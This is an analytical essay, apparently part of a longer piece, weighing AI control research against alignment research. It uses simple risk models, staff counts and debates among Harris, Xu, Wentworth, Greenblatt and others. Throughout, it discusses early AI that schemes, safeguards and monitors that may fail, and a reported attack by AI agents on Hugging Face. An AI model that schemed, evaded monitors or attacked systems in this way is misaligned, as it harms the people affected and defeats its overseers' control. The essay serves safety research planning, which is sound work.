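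Few people are sure how dangerous superintelligence is, and that uncertainty reduces alignment's advantage over control. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the later risk is 99 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it is only 30 percent. With an early risk of 10 percent in both cases, a unit of control adds 0.7 percentage points of survival on average and a unit of alignment adds 2.9. Alignment's advantage falls from a factor of 18 to about four. Most of the benefit of either comes from the milder case, because in the other case people will probably die whatever they do.

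### Links between the stages

So far, control has affected only the early stage and alignment only the later one. If safety research by controlled AI raised later survival from 1 to 2 percent, control would give

95% × 2% = 1.9%

which is slightly better than alignment's 1.8 percent. The ranking flips, but only because the controlled AI's research achieves as much as a billion dollars spent directly on alignment. To draw level, it would have to achieve about nine-tenths as much. With a later risk of 30 percent, two-thirds as much would be enough, so control's indirect benefits count for more with people who are moderately worried about superintelligence than with those who are almost certain of disaster.

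Alignment helps indirectly too, because a method that makes early AI less likely to scheme lowers the early risk. If a billion dollars of alignment work also reduced that risk from 10 to 5 percent, survival would again be 1.9 percent and alignment and control would do equally well, though nobody has measured either effect.

Control could also make the later stage more dangerous, by speeding up the race or making companies overconfident. A fairly small side effect of this kind can cancel the whole benefit of control. In the example with a 30 percent later risk, a unit of control does no good overall if it lowers later survival from 70 percent to 66.5 percent.

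The comparison also depends on where the early stage ends. After talking with Wentworth, another commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* distinguished weak general AI, AI about as clever as the cleverest humans, and overwhelming superintelligence. One guess in the discussion is that control would still work at the middle level, though it would be harder and people might get less out of the AI. Suppose the risks at these levels are 5, 20 and 30 percent, and that one unit of control doubles the odds of survival at both lower levels, while one unit of alignment doubles them at the top level. Overall survival rises from 53.2 percent to 60.6 percent with control, or to 62.6 percent with alignment. Control does nearly as well as alignment here because it now covers a dangerous middle period that the two-stage model doesn't treat separately.

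### What favours each

The model can't determine what the risks are or how much a year of work will achieve. Both depend on conditions that people can argue about separately.

| Condition | Favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Early AI arrives soon | Control | Safeguards don't need a scientific breakthrough |
| Early AI arrives late | Alignment | Slower research has time to pay off |
| AI stays near human level for a long time | Control | People can get more research out of controlled AI |
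| Superintelligence follows quickly | Alignment done in advance | Little time remains for AI to do the research |
| Early AI is likely to scheme | Control, unless later AI becomes much more dangerous too | More of the danger comes at the early stage |
| Nobody can make progress on aligning superintelligence | Control | The larger danger is out of reach |
| People can't measure what an AI is able to do | Alignment | Control evaluations may give false reassurance |
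| Companies have little willingness to act | Cheap control | A small team can run it without much support |
| Governments cooperate for years | Alignment, with control in the meantime | Research has time to mature |

### Time before early AI and time after it

A project helps only if people finish it before they need it. Suppose that a control project will take two years and an alignment project eight. A researcher thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the control project will be ready for early AI, and a 25 percent chance that the alignment project will be ready for superintelligence. With risks of 10 and 30 percent, and a full unit of benefit from either project if it is ready, the average gains are

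- control: 90% × 3.3 points = 3.0 points
- alignment: 25% × 11.1 points = 2.8 points

Control comes out just ahead, but alignment would if its project had more than about a 27 percent chance of being ready. The deadline for alignment may also be later than it looks, since work on superintelligence doesn't have to be ready when the first useful AI arrives.

Some people may have reason to plan for a date other than the most likely one. In a discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, one commenter points out that alignment plans differ enormously in usefulness, so the best plan for someone to work on may be one that helps only in a minority of possible futures. Another commenter had argued for years that general AI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, and thought people kept planning for the 2030s because good near-term plans are hard to think of. This commenter saw Redwood Research's work on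 control as a welcome exception.

Short timelines favour control if early AI is close, but they weaken one of the main arguments for it if superintelligence follows soon afterwards. If superintelligence arrives within months of early AI, controlled AI has little time to produce useful research, and people have to rely mostly on what they already know. Both conditions hold on the timeline that speakers used at *ControlConf 2026*, in which an automated coder arrives in mid-2028 and superintelligence a year later.

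People also disagree about whether speed is dangerous in itself. *Plan A by AI 2040* reviews a scenario in which governments agree to slow AI down, and discusses Tom Davidson's worry that companies might build up huge amounts of computing power during such an agreement. If the agreement then collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than if there had never been one. The reviewer doubts that speed is clearly a major cause of risk. What people know about alignment when the race begins may matter more, and they would have learned more by then. If the reviewer is right, early alignment research keeps much of its value even if AI later improves very quickly.

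### How likely early AI is to scheme

Control can achieve more when scheming is more likely. In the earlier worked example, a scheming AI caused a catastrophe half the time, so a 20 percent chance of scheming gives an early risk of 10 percent, and a 60 percent chance gives 30 percent.

Wentworth puts the early risk between 2 and 20 percent. With an early risk of 2 percent and a later risk of 30 percent, a unit of control adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival, and a unit of alignment adds 12.1. If the early risk is 20 percent instead, control adds 6.2 points and alignment adds 9.9. Control becomes about nine times as valuable across the range but never overtakes alignment. To prefer control, someone would need to think that early AI is more dangerous than Wentworth allows, that superintelligence is less dangerous than assumed here, or that a year of work on control achieves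 more than a year of work on alignment.

Discovering that early AI systems scheme wouldn't necessarily change the ranking either. As Roger argues, it would suggest that alignment is harder than people thought, so later AI would probably be more dangerous too. If the early risk rose from 10 to 30 percent and the later risk from 30 to 50 percent, a unit of control would multiply the chance of survival by 1.18 and a unit of alignment would multiply it by 1.33. A company that had just caught its AI scheming would still need better safeguards immediately, whatever the field as a whole should study.

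### How much a year of work achieves

The results depend heavily on the assumption that equal spending doubles the odds at either stage. With a later risk of 99 percent, this assumption makes alignment look 18 times as valuable as control. But the risk might be that high because nobody knows how to make progress. If a billion dollars of alignment work raised the later odds by only about 5 percent instead of doubling them, it would do no more good than the control work. Wentworth's pessimism about superintelligence therefore counts in favour of alignment research only if that research can make some difference.

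If the later risk is 30 percent, alignment work has to raise the odds of avoiding it by 20 percent to match a unit of control, which means reducing the risk to about 26 percent. But control might do better than one unit. In the earlier worked example, it reduced the early risk from 10 percent to between 1 and 4 percent. To match that, alignment work would have to reduce the later risk from 30 percent to between 23 and 25 percent. Someone could reasonably think this is quite achievable or far beyond what one more project could do.

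In *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, Harris tries to compare what one more researcher would achieve in each field. He expects control researchers to run out of good ideas about twice as fast as alignment researchers, because they have fewer possibilities to explore. But he estimates that only 5 to 6 percent of technical safety researchers work on control, compared with 20 to 25 percent on alignment. Taking both into account, he gives control a twofold boost for being neglected. He still favors alignment, because his other arguments lead him to think control work has about a quarter of the impact of alignment work.

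Harris also accepts that people find it easier to choose useful projects in control. Researchers largely agree on what an attempted takeover would look like but disagree about why an AI would become misaligned, so a lot of alignment work may miss the main problem. One of his commenters adds that outside researchers may achieve little by doing alignment work that AI companies would do anyway. This objection applies less to research on aligning superintelligence, which does little for this year's products.

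Control is limited by how accurately developers can judge an AI's abilities. *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* accepts that control looks fairly tractable today, and recommends monitors for suspicious behaviour because they are cheap and have almost no downside. But if developers underestimate how well an AI could defeat their safeguards, those safeguards may add very little safety. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that developers have made this mistake and that their safeguards are useless as a result. A control project meant to reduce the early risk from 10 to 5 percent would then reduce it to only 7.5 percent on average. In that case, better ways of measuring what AI can do would be worth more than further safeguards.

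### A lead over rivals and the will to use it

Safety research needs time, and someone has to be willing to provide it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes what people might do with different amounts of political will.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they have to work with | What they try to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About ten years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
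| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years | Make a concentrated effort on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months | Work on misalignment and hand off quickly, perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power | Get research out of AI and prepare a hand-off that might be safe |

A fifth plan, Plan E, covers the case where almost nobody is making an effort, and its priority is to create political will. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. That difference is far larger than the effect of any single unit of control or alignment in the two-stage model.

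Greenblatt nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. The model suggests one reason. If the overall chance of survival is S, doubling the odds raises it by

S × (1 − S) / (1 + S)

At Plan A's risk of 7 percent, the gain is about 3 percentage points. At Plan E's risk of 75 percent, it would be 15 points, but almost nobody would be there to use the research. The gain is largest, at about 17 points, when the risk is 59 percent. Preparing for a situation therefore helps most when the situation is dangerous but not hopeless, as long as someone in it will use the research.

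In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris describes a situation like Plan D. Ten employees of an AI company are seriously worried about misalignment, while the company mostly pays lip service to it. They could gather evidence of the danger, put safeguards in place or do alignment research. Their safeguards have to use little computing power, because he imagines the team having perhaps 3 percent of the company's total. The safeguards also can't get in the way of other people's work, or the company will drop them. This is one of his reasons for working on control, where one team can often handle most of the complexity itself.

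Rohin Shah thought this was too optimistic. In his experience, almost anything useful disrupts someone else's work, and he guessed that the team would get more like 0.3 percent of the computing power. But he thought the team could still do useful work with that, and could probably monitor the company's own use of AI after the fact. Other commenters warned that a company might keep its teams from sharing information, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment.

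What researchers elsewhere should do depends on which companies are ahead. If one careless company leads, Shlegeris suggests that more careful companies should consider doing safety research the leader can adopt, even if that means doing less to reduce the risk from their own AI. If several companies are level and some are careless, he wants worried employees at the careless ones to concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there and leave research that benefits everyone to people at more careful companies. In that case, control deserves priority at the careless companies, while the careful ones can do more alignment research.

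A careful company with a lead has more options. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* imagines such a company, Magma, in the period before AI makes software research more than three times as fast. Magma should advance its AI aggressively and spend most of its safety budget on preparation, particularly on raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI, and preparing extreme security. Much of this overlaps with control. This plan suits a company that expects AI to do most of the alignment research later, but it would be a poor use of money if the AI produced slop.

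The AI 2040 scenario suggests that control would still matter under Plan A, even though people would have ten years to work on alignment. In the scenario, governments nearly halt AI progress around 2035, when AI matches the top human experts at nearly every task, and people hand over control in 2040. During those five years, the world would be using possibly misaligned AI that is about as capable as Redwood's safeguards could plausibly handle. A long pause at that level would also give controlled AI far more time to do research than it would have in a race.

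The hand-over would depend on alignment. The scenario's writers expect researchers to develop reliable lie detection for AI, and the reviewer gives this about a 70 percent chance of happening in time. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't expose an AI that mistakenly believed it was aligned. The writers also considered stopping almost all AI research indefinitely, but they preferred Plan A, partly because such a stop would slow some of the most promising safety research.

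### When the will to act can change

Researchers can also try to change how much political will there is. A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* says the plan assumes governments won't react in time, so it relies mainly on control and automated research inside companies. The commenter finds this assumption plausible, but points out that the plan leaves out any work that would make the US government more likely to step in, or to do something useful if it did.

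In the two-stage model, a halt before superintelligence is another way to survive. If *p* is the chance of a halt that lasts, the chance of surviving the later stage becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) × s₂

When s₂ is 1 percent, raising *p* from zero to 1 percent does about as much good as doubling s₂ through alignment work. People who think superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone therefore have a strong reason to compare both kinds of technical work with efforts to bring about a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, favours a strategy of this kind. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, that strategy depends on fewer conditions than the alternatives Barnett and Scher consider and can succeed in several ways.

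Control might make a halt more likely. A year after Wentworth published his essay, one reader wrote that it gave too little weight to the chance that AI weaker than superintelligence would produce convincing evidence of the danger and so make people more careful. The reader thought control would help a bit, by letting researchers run more experiments on dangerous AI at the right time, but that other kinds of work would help more. In the same discussion, a participant suggested that people might be more cautious if a weak AI openly schemed and bargained with them than if control worked well and nobody had any frightening evidence. Another expected people to be scared in the second case too, but thought the pressure to race would matter more.

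## How do researchers divide their effort and choose projects?

Knowing which conditions favour control or alignment doesn't tell anyone how many people should work on each, or what a particular researcher should do next. For that, people need to estimate marginal value, which they often break into three factors:

marginal value = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is how much risk solving the whole problem would remove. Tractability is the share of the problem that 1 percent more work would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more researcher would increase the work under way, so it shrinks as a field grows.

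In July 2026, Alec Harris estimated that about 40 of 750 full-time technical safety staff worked on control and about 180 on alignment. One more person would therefore add 2.5 percent to control but only 0.56 percent to alignment. Suppose that solving control would remove 10 percentage points of risk, that solving alignment would remove 30, and that 1 percent more work solves 0.1 percent of either problem. The next researcher then removes

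- in control: 10 × 0.1% × 2.5 = 0.025 points
- in alignment: 30 × 0.1% × 0.56 = 0.017 points

In this example, the next researcher should choose control because alignment is three times as important but 4.5 times as crowded. If solving alignment would remove more than 45 points, they should choose alignment instead.

### The recommended splits

People have recommended very different divisions of effort. The table converts each recommendation into staff numbers, using Harris's count and keeping the two fields' total at 220 where the recommendation allows.

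| Who | Recommendation | Staff on control |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's estimate of the current split | 4.5 to 1 for alignment | 40 |
| Redwood Research (2024) | At least about as much control as alignment | About 110 or more |
| Xu | About equal | 110 |
| Shlegeris | At least about 20 percent of all safety research | 150 or more |
| A commenter on Harris's post | 3 or 4 to 1 for alignment | 44 to 55 |
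| Harris | 8 to 1 for alignment | 24, or 40 if alignment grows to 320 |

Redwood chose to work on control on the grounds that it is easier to test and needs no breakthrough. Xu stressed that control was tractable and neglected. Shlegeris thinks that stopping early scheming AIs helps no matter what happens later. Harris, however, expects safeguards to fail before alignment methods do.

The commenter who preferred 3 or 4 to 1 agreed with Harris that alignment deserved significantly more people. Alignment work on near-future AI had become easier, because researchers could now experiment on models closer to the ones that matter. But the commenter thought Harris underestimated how long safeguards would hold. Another commenter, impressed by how useful control could be before AI starts to scheme, suggested "2/3-1". That could mean two or three to one, or slightly more control than alignment.

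Some of these recommendations are more similar than they look. Harris would move people into alignment from other subjects, such as interpretability, rather than from control. With 40 people on control, his ratio requires 320 on alignment, so 140 of the 530 people who work on neither would have to switch. Someone who wants a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 is asking for only a few more control researchers than Harris thinks there are already.

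Xu's claim that 45 percent of alignment researchers should switch to control also depends on how many people work in each area to begin with. By Harris's count, an equal split would mean moving 70 of the 180 people on alignment, or 39 percent.

The definition of control matters as well. One commenter on *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* said that control, in the broad sense, covers anything that keeps people safe if an AI isn't aligned. In the narrow sense, it means planning for the worst case, in practice mostly with black-box methods, which don't depend on understanding a model's inner workings. The commenter thought the even split made sense for the broad meaning, but that Xu's claim about tractability applied better to the narrow one. Someone replying from Redwood's side regretted having concentrated so much on black-box methods. These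 had looked attractive because they supported clear, cautious safety arguments, but companies now seemed unlikely to make such arguments at all.

### Where 8 to 1 comes from

Harris gives his inputs and his answer without writing out the steps between them, but a simple model reproduces the result. Assume that doubling the staff in a field halves the value of the next researcher. Harris judges that alignment work is about four times as valuable as control work at equal staffing, and that control runs out of good ideas about twice as fast. In arbitrary units, the next researcher is then worth

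- in alignment: 4 / (staff on alignment)
- in control: 1 / (2 × staff on control)

With 180 and 40 people, these come to 0.022 and 0.0125, so the next person achieves about 1.8 times as much in alignment. The two are equal when

staff on alignment = 4 × 2 × staff on control

which is 8 to 1. The model also explains why Harris gives control only a twofold boost for being neglected. Alignment has 4.5 times as many people, but each person in control uses up ideas twice as fast, and 4.5 / 2 is a little over 2.

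The headcounts drop out of the final ratio. They determine how far the field is from 8 to 1, but the target itself depends on the other assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Best ratio of alignment to control |
|---|---|
| None | 8 to 1 |
| Alignment is only twice as valuable | 4 to 1 |
| The two are equally valuable | 2 to 1 |
| Control runs out of ideas no faster than alignment | 4 to 1 |
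| The two are equal in both respects | 1 to 1 |
| Doubling the staff cuts the next researcher's value by three-quarters | 4 to 1 |
| Doubling the staff cuts it by only about 30 percent | 32 to 1 |

The last two rows concern how quickly returns diminish, which the participants hardly discussed. If extra people remain almost as useful as the first ones, nearly everyone should go to the more valuable field. If extra people quickly become less useful, even someone who agrees with Harris about everything else should want a more even split.

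The calculation may also count control's smaller stock of ideas twice. Harris asks whether control or alignment work would have more impact if equal numbers of people did each. If his factor of four already reflects that smaller stock, he shouldn't also multiply by two for it. The ratio would then be 4 to 1, and the field would need hardly any change.

Harris doesn't claim much precision. The factor of four sums up his arguments about the control window and several smaller points, and he wrote that being off from the ideal ratio by a factor of two wouldn't be egregious. That allows anything from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, which includes part of what his critic recommended.

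### How many people work on each

The headcounts are rough and depend on who is included. When Harris adds independent researchers, people on fellowships and university groups, he gets about 100 people on control and 300 on alignment out of 1,500, which lowers the current ratio of alignment to control researchers from 4.5:1 to 3:1.

Harris started from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and adjusted its figures by judgement. The analysis estimates that there were 604 full-time technical staff in 2025, based on what it calls an intuitive guess for each organisation, made after checking team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The number had been growing by about 21 percent a year, which would bring it to around 730 in 2026, close to Harris's 750.

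The breakdown by subject is much less reliable, because each organisation gets a single label. Only Redwood Research, with ten people, and Luthien, with one, count as AI control, which is less than 2 percent of the total. All 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute count as evaluators, though the institute also works on control. If 20 of them work on control, including them would almost triple the control total. The analysis has no general category for alignment, and all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff count as interpretability researchers.

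One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed in the analysis. Another noticed that estimates for past years rose with each edition, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. The author replied that the newer edition covered more organisations and assumed that each had had its current number of staff since its founding, which inflates the estimates for early years. The upward revisions are therefore weak evidence of a large undercount today.

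A second survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers a year of papers and forum posts on alignment and organises about 800 links by topic. Its table lists 22 papers on control and puts the number of full-time staff between 5 and 50. The contributors it names include Redwood, the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Harris's narrower figure of 40 is within this range, but his broader figure of 100 is twice its upper limit.

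This uncertainty can reverse the advice. If only 11 people worked on control and 180 on alignment, the ratio would already be about 16 to 1, and under Harris's rule, more people should work on control. Eleven is almost certainly too low, but using a target ratio requires knowing who counts as a control researcher.

Counting people also leaves out money, so equal headcounts needn't mean equal effort. Two researchers with a large computing budget might do more experiments than ten without one. The survey's table lists Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, as backers of research on shaping models' characters, but lists no funders for control.

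### Whether to work only on the bottleneck

John Wentworth rejects comparing small gains. His argument with Xu began when Xu suggested that people had neglected control because they thought in terms of a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would make the world safe. Xu argued against this view that many modest actions can add up to a large change, just as many small numbers can have a large sum.

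Wentworth replied that Xu had called control tractable and neglected but hadn't claimed that it was important. He accused Xu of an "epsilon fallacy", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. Wentworth said that in practice a few factors usually account for most of a result, and that work that doesn't address a current bottleneck is "approximately useless". He would rather have a thousand people work on a major bottleneck, each with a low chance of success, than make steady progress on something that isn't one.

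The arithmetic can support him. If each of a thousand people has an independent one in 1,000 chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. But if they all misunderstand the problem in the same way, the chance may be close to zero.

Xu answered that people should work where an extra unit of effort reduces risk the most, which may not be where the risk is largest. He thought people could also err in the opposite direction, by pursuing any chance, however slim, to reduce a very large risk. He also doubted that anyone could reliably predict a complex project's bottleneck by thinking about it, since people usually find it by trying many things. Work on a possible bottleneck either removes the threat or shows others that it may be the real one.

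Two of the simple models used earlier show when each view is right. If humanity has to survive two stages in turn, its overall chance of survival can't exceed its chance of surviving the more dangerous stage. With a 90 percent chance of surviving early AI and a 1 percent chance of surviving superintelligence, perfect control would raise overall survival only from 0.9 to 1 percent, and Wentworth's "approximately useless" would be a fair description. With chances of 80 and 70 percent, perfecting the first stage would raise overall survival from 56 to 70 percent, so work on the safer stage would be far from useless.

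With two lines of defence, strengthening either one reduces the risk, so neither is a bottleneck. Xu referred to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which a disaster has to pass through holes in every layer of protection.

Uncertainty about the bottleneck also helps Xu. Imagine a researcher who is 80 percent sure that the bottleneck is aligning superintelligence and gives control a 20 percent chance. If a year's work has a 1 percent chance of a useful result on the first and a 10 percent chance on the second, the chance of a useful result at the bottleneck is

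- alignment: 80% × 1% = 0.8%
- control: 20% × 10% = 2%

The researcher should choose control despite believing that it probably isn't the bottleneck. If the researcher is 95 percent confident in that belief, the figures become 0.95 and 0.5 percent, and alignment becomes the better choice.

Wentworth accepted that not knowing the bottleneck would be a reasonable reply, but thought people already knew enough to identify it. Xu joked that they now disagreed about how to tell when one has enough information. Xu agreed that working on bottlenecks is better when people can find them, and supported Wentworth in pursuing the one he believed he had found. He argued for control partly because so little work had been done on it that more would help people find the bottleneck. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, after two more years of research and a real attack by AI agents.

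### What companies already pay for

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models behave well. The commenter who favoured a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 pointed out that company support makes it cheaper to get people working on this kind of alignment than on control, which is a reason for the field to do more of it. But the same commenter noted that company support also leaves less for outsiders to add.

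Harris admitted that he hadn't allowed for the second effect. His ratio was for everyone, including safety staff at the companies, and he worked out what it might mean for outsiders. Suppose that the companies do 16 units of alignment work for every unit of control, and that outsiders do just as much alignment work. To reach 8 to 1 overall, the outsiders need three units of control:

(16 + 16) / (1 + 3) = 8

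Outsiders should therefore do about 5.3 units of alignment work for each unit of control work. If companies did much less control work than this estimate assumes, outsiders would have to do more of it. Averages also hide differences within alignment, since companies neglect some parts of it almost completely. Someone could follow Harris's advice by working on one of those parts, but would do little good in a crowded one.

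### Who does the work

A recommended split describes an average researcher, but individuals differ a great deal. In Harris's model, the next person achieves about 1.8 times as much in alignment as in control. Someone who is twice as productive in control as in alignment should therefore choose control, even if they accept all his numbers.

Xu, by contrast, was urging alignment researchers to consider switching to control while he spent most of his own time on the research programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC works on the theory of alignment and tries to find explanations of what goes on inside neural networks, then use them to detect and correct misalignment. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only four people there, so this part of alignment has even fewer researchers than control. The researcher who has since taken over ARC also thinks the field undervalues such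 work.

Xu has applied the same reasoning to employers, suggesting that too many safety researchers may have gone to Anthropic compared with Google DeepMind, possibly because Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place to work. That is a reasonable thing to care about, but it may draw people away from where they would achieve the most. He also warned that anyone who joins a leading AI company might later seem "corrupted", particularly after a serious AI disaster. For some people, the choice of employer may therefore matter as much as the choice between control and alignment.

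### Projects with visible progress

Researchers also learn faster when they can see whether their work is succeeding. Fabien Roger thinks this favours control, but Harris isn't convinced. A schemer might use strategies quite unlike the red team's, the software around future models might look very different, and the models might have abilities that make secret cooperation easier. He suspects that experiments in both fields help mainly by making people think in detail about what to do.

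In the discussion of Sam Marks's proposal for measuring alignment auditing, a control researcher thought control's advantage was smaller in having a good measure today and much larger in having one when dangerous systems exist. Marks suggested this might be because control evaluations mostly test what a model can do, so people could run the same evaluation on a new model even if developers had built and trained it in a new way.

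If this is right, control research done now is useful when it improves the safeguards or the method of testing them, even if this year's scores don't apply to later models. Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work* makes a similar point about control evaluations, which people can use both to measure risk and to develop better safeguards. It says that models at the time weren't risky, so measuring their risk provided little of the evaluations' value. Since the attack on Hugging Face, that view of the models' risk looks out of date for harm short of a catastrophe.

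### Projects that serve both aims

Many researchers don't have to choose between control and alignment, because one project can help with both. Xu's examples include methods for overseeing AI and studies of models deliberately made deceptive. He wants more people to ask how such work could be useful even if it fails to produce an aligned AI.

Suppose that a shared project does 60 percent as much for control as a pure control project would, and 60 percent as much for alignment as a pure alignment project would. If the pure projects are equally valuable, the shared one is worth 1.2 times as much as either. If alignment work is worth 1.8 times as much as control work, as in Harris's model, then

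shared project: 60% × 1.8 + 60% × 1 = 1.68

which is slightly less than the 1.8 from the pure alignment project. Shared projects are therefore most attractive to people who are unsure which field is more valuable.

A control researcher's priorities can extend beyond control. In Ryan Greenblatt's rough notes from 2026 on the best candidates for a big push in technical safety, only one group of projects is mainly about control. That group, which he describes as "actually do control", includes improving monitoring, testing it with red teams and looking for rogue deployments. Greenblatt also wants better experiments on how misalignment arises and spreads, ways to read what AIs are thinking if they stop reasoning in text, and preparation for a hand-off. He suggests publicly rating AI models for sloppy or misleading work, too. Customers also dislike such work, so the ratings might put pressure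 on companies to reduce it.

Greenblatt's preparations for a hand-off include making AI better at conceptual work. One reader objected that if his view of how to achieve safety is wrong, this might mostly justify making AI more capable. Greenblatt partly agreed, but thought the effect on overall progress would be small. He thought people should ask whether ordinary AI developers would soon do the same work anyway, and how much it would speed up AI in general.

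### Work that can wait

A researcher also has to decide what to do now and what to leave to future AI. In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a supporter of control argues that today's researchers will struggle to compete with future AI researchers on the problem of AI too capable to control. If AI-assisted researchers will be better at that work in every way, today's researchers can leave it to them and concentrate on getting safely through the early period. The supporter still wants some research on what to do if safeguards fail even on the weakest AIs that are very useful.

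The other participant said that this way of thinking was perhaps what they feared most about the control approach. It works only if the later researchers have enough time and produce something better than slop. Some work also can't wait because the later researchers will depend on it. For example, people need ways to judge an AI's conceptual research before they rely on it, and an AI that is bad at judging arguments can't help much with developing those methods.

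### One researcher's choice

A hypothetical machine-learning engineer who used to work in computer security has a year to spend and two offers, both based on work in Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. The first is a control project on simulated control evaluations, which test safeguards in conditions closer to real use. The second is a project to make AI better at conceptual reasoning, which Redwood thinks alignment research especially needs.

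She first compares the importance of the two projects. The control project deals with schemers and with agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The reasoning project deals with slop and with the conceptual questions that trouble Wei Dai. She thinks the reasoning project's problems are about three times as important.

The control project is easier to carry out, because she can see what counts as success and repeat the tests on each new model. She gives it a 60 percent chance of producing something useful. She gives the reasoning project 30 percent, because she can grade an AI's philosophical arguments only on questions where people already agree about the answer.

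She then asks who would do the work without her. Companies want models that reason well, so she guesses that only half of what she achieved on the reasoning project would be new. For the control project, she puts it at 70 percent. Finally, she expects her security experience to make her 1.5 times as productive on control. Multiplying these together gives

- control project: 1 × 60% × 70% × 1.5 = 0.63
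- reasoning project: 3 × 30% × 50% × 1 = 0.45

She should take the control project. Without her background in security, its value would fall to 0.42, slightly below that of the reasoning project. The reasoning project would also be the better choice if she thought its problems were more than 4.2 times as important as the control project's. A reader of Wentworth who believes that slop matters five to ten times as much as scheming should therefore choose the reasoning project, even with her skills.

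The calculation leaves out some side effects. Her control tests might also help alignment researchers by showing what a model can hide. Better reasoning could help people judge every kind of safety research, but it might also speed up AI development.

She trusts the 60 and 30 percent estimates least, and she can improve them before committing to a project. A METR employee and a Redwood employee once spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, so a short pilot can be worthwhile. She could pilot each project for three weeks. If experts couldn't agree on which of an AI's arguments were better, she would lower her estimate for the reasoning project. If her simulated attacks were so artificial that the model always recognized them as tests, she would lower the other estimate.
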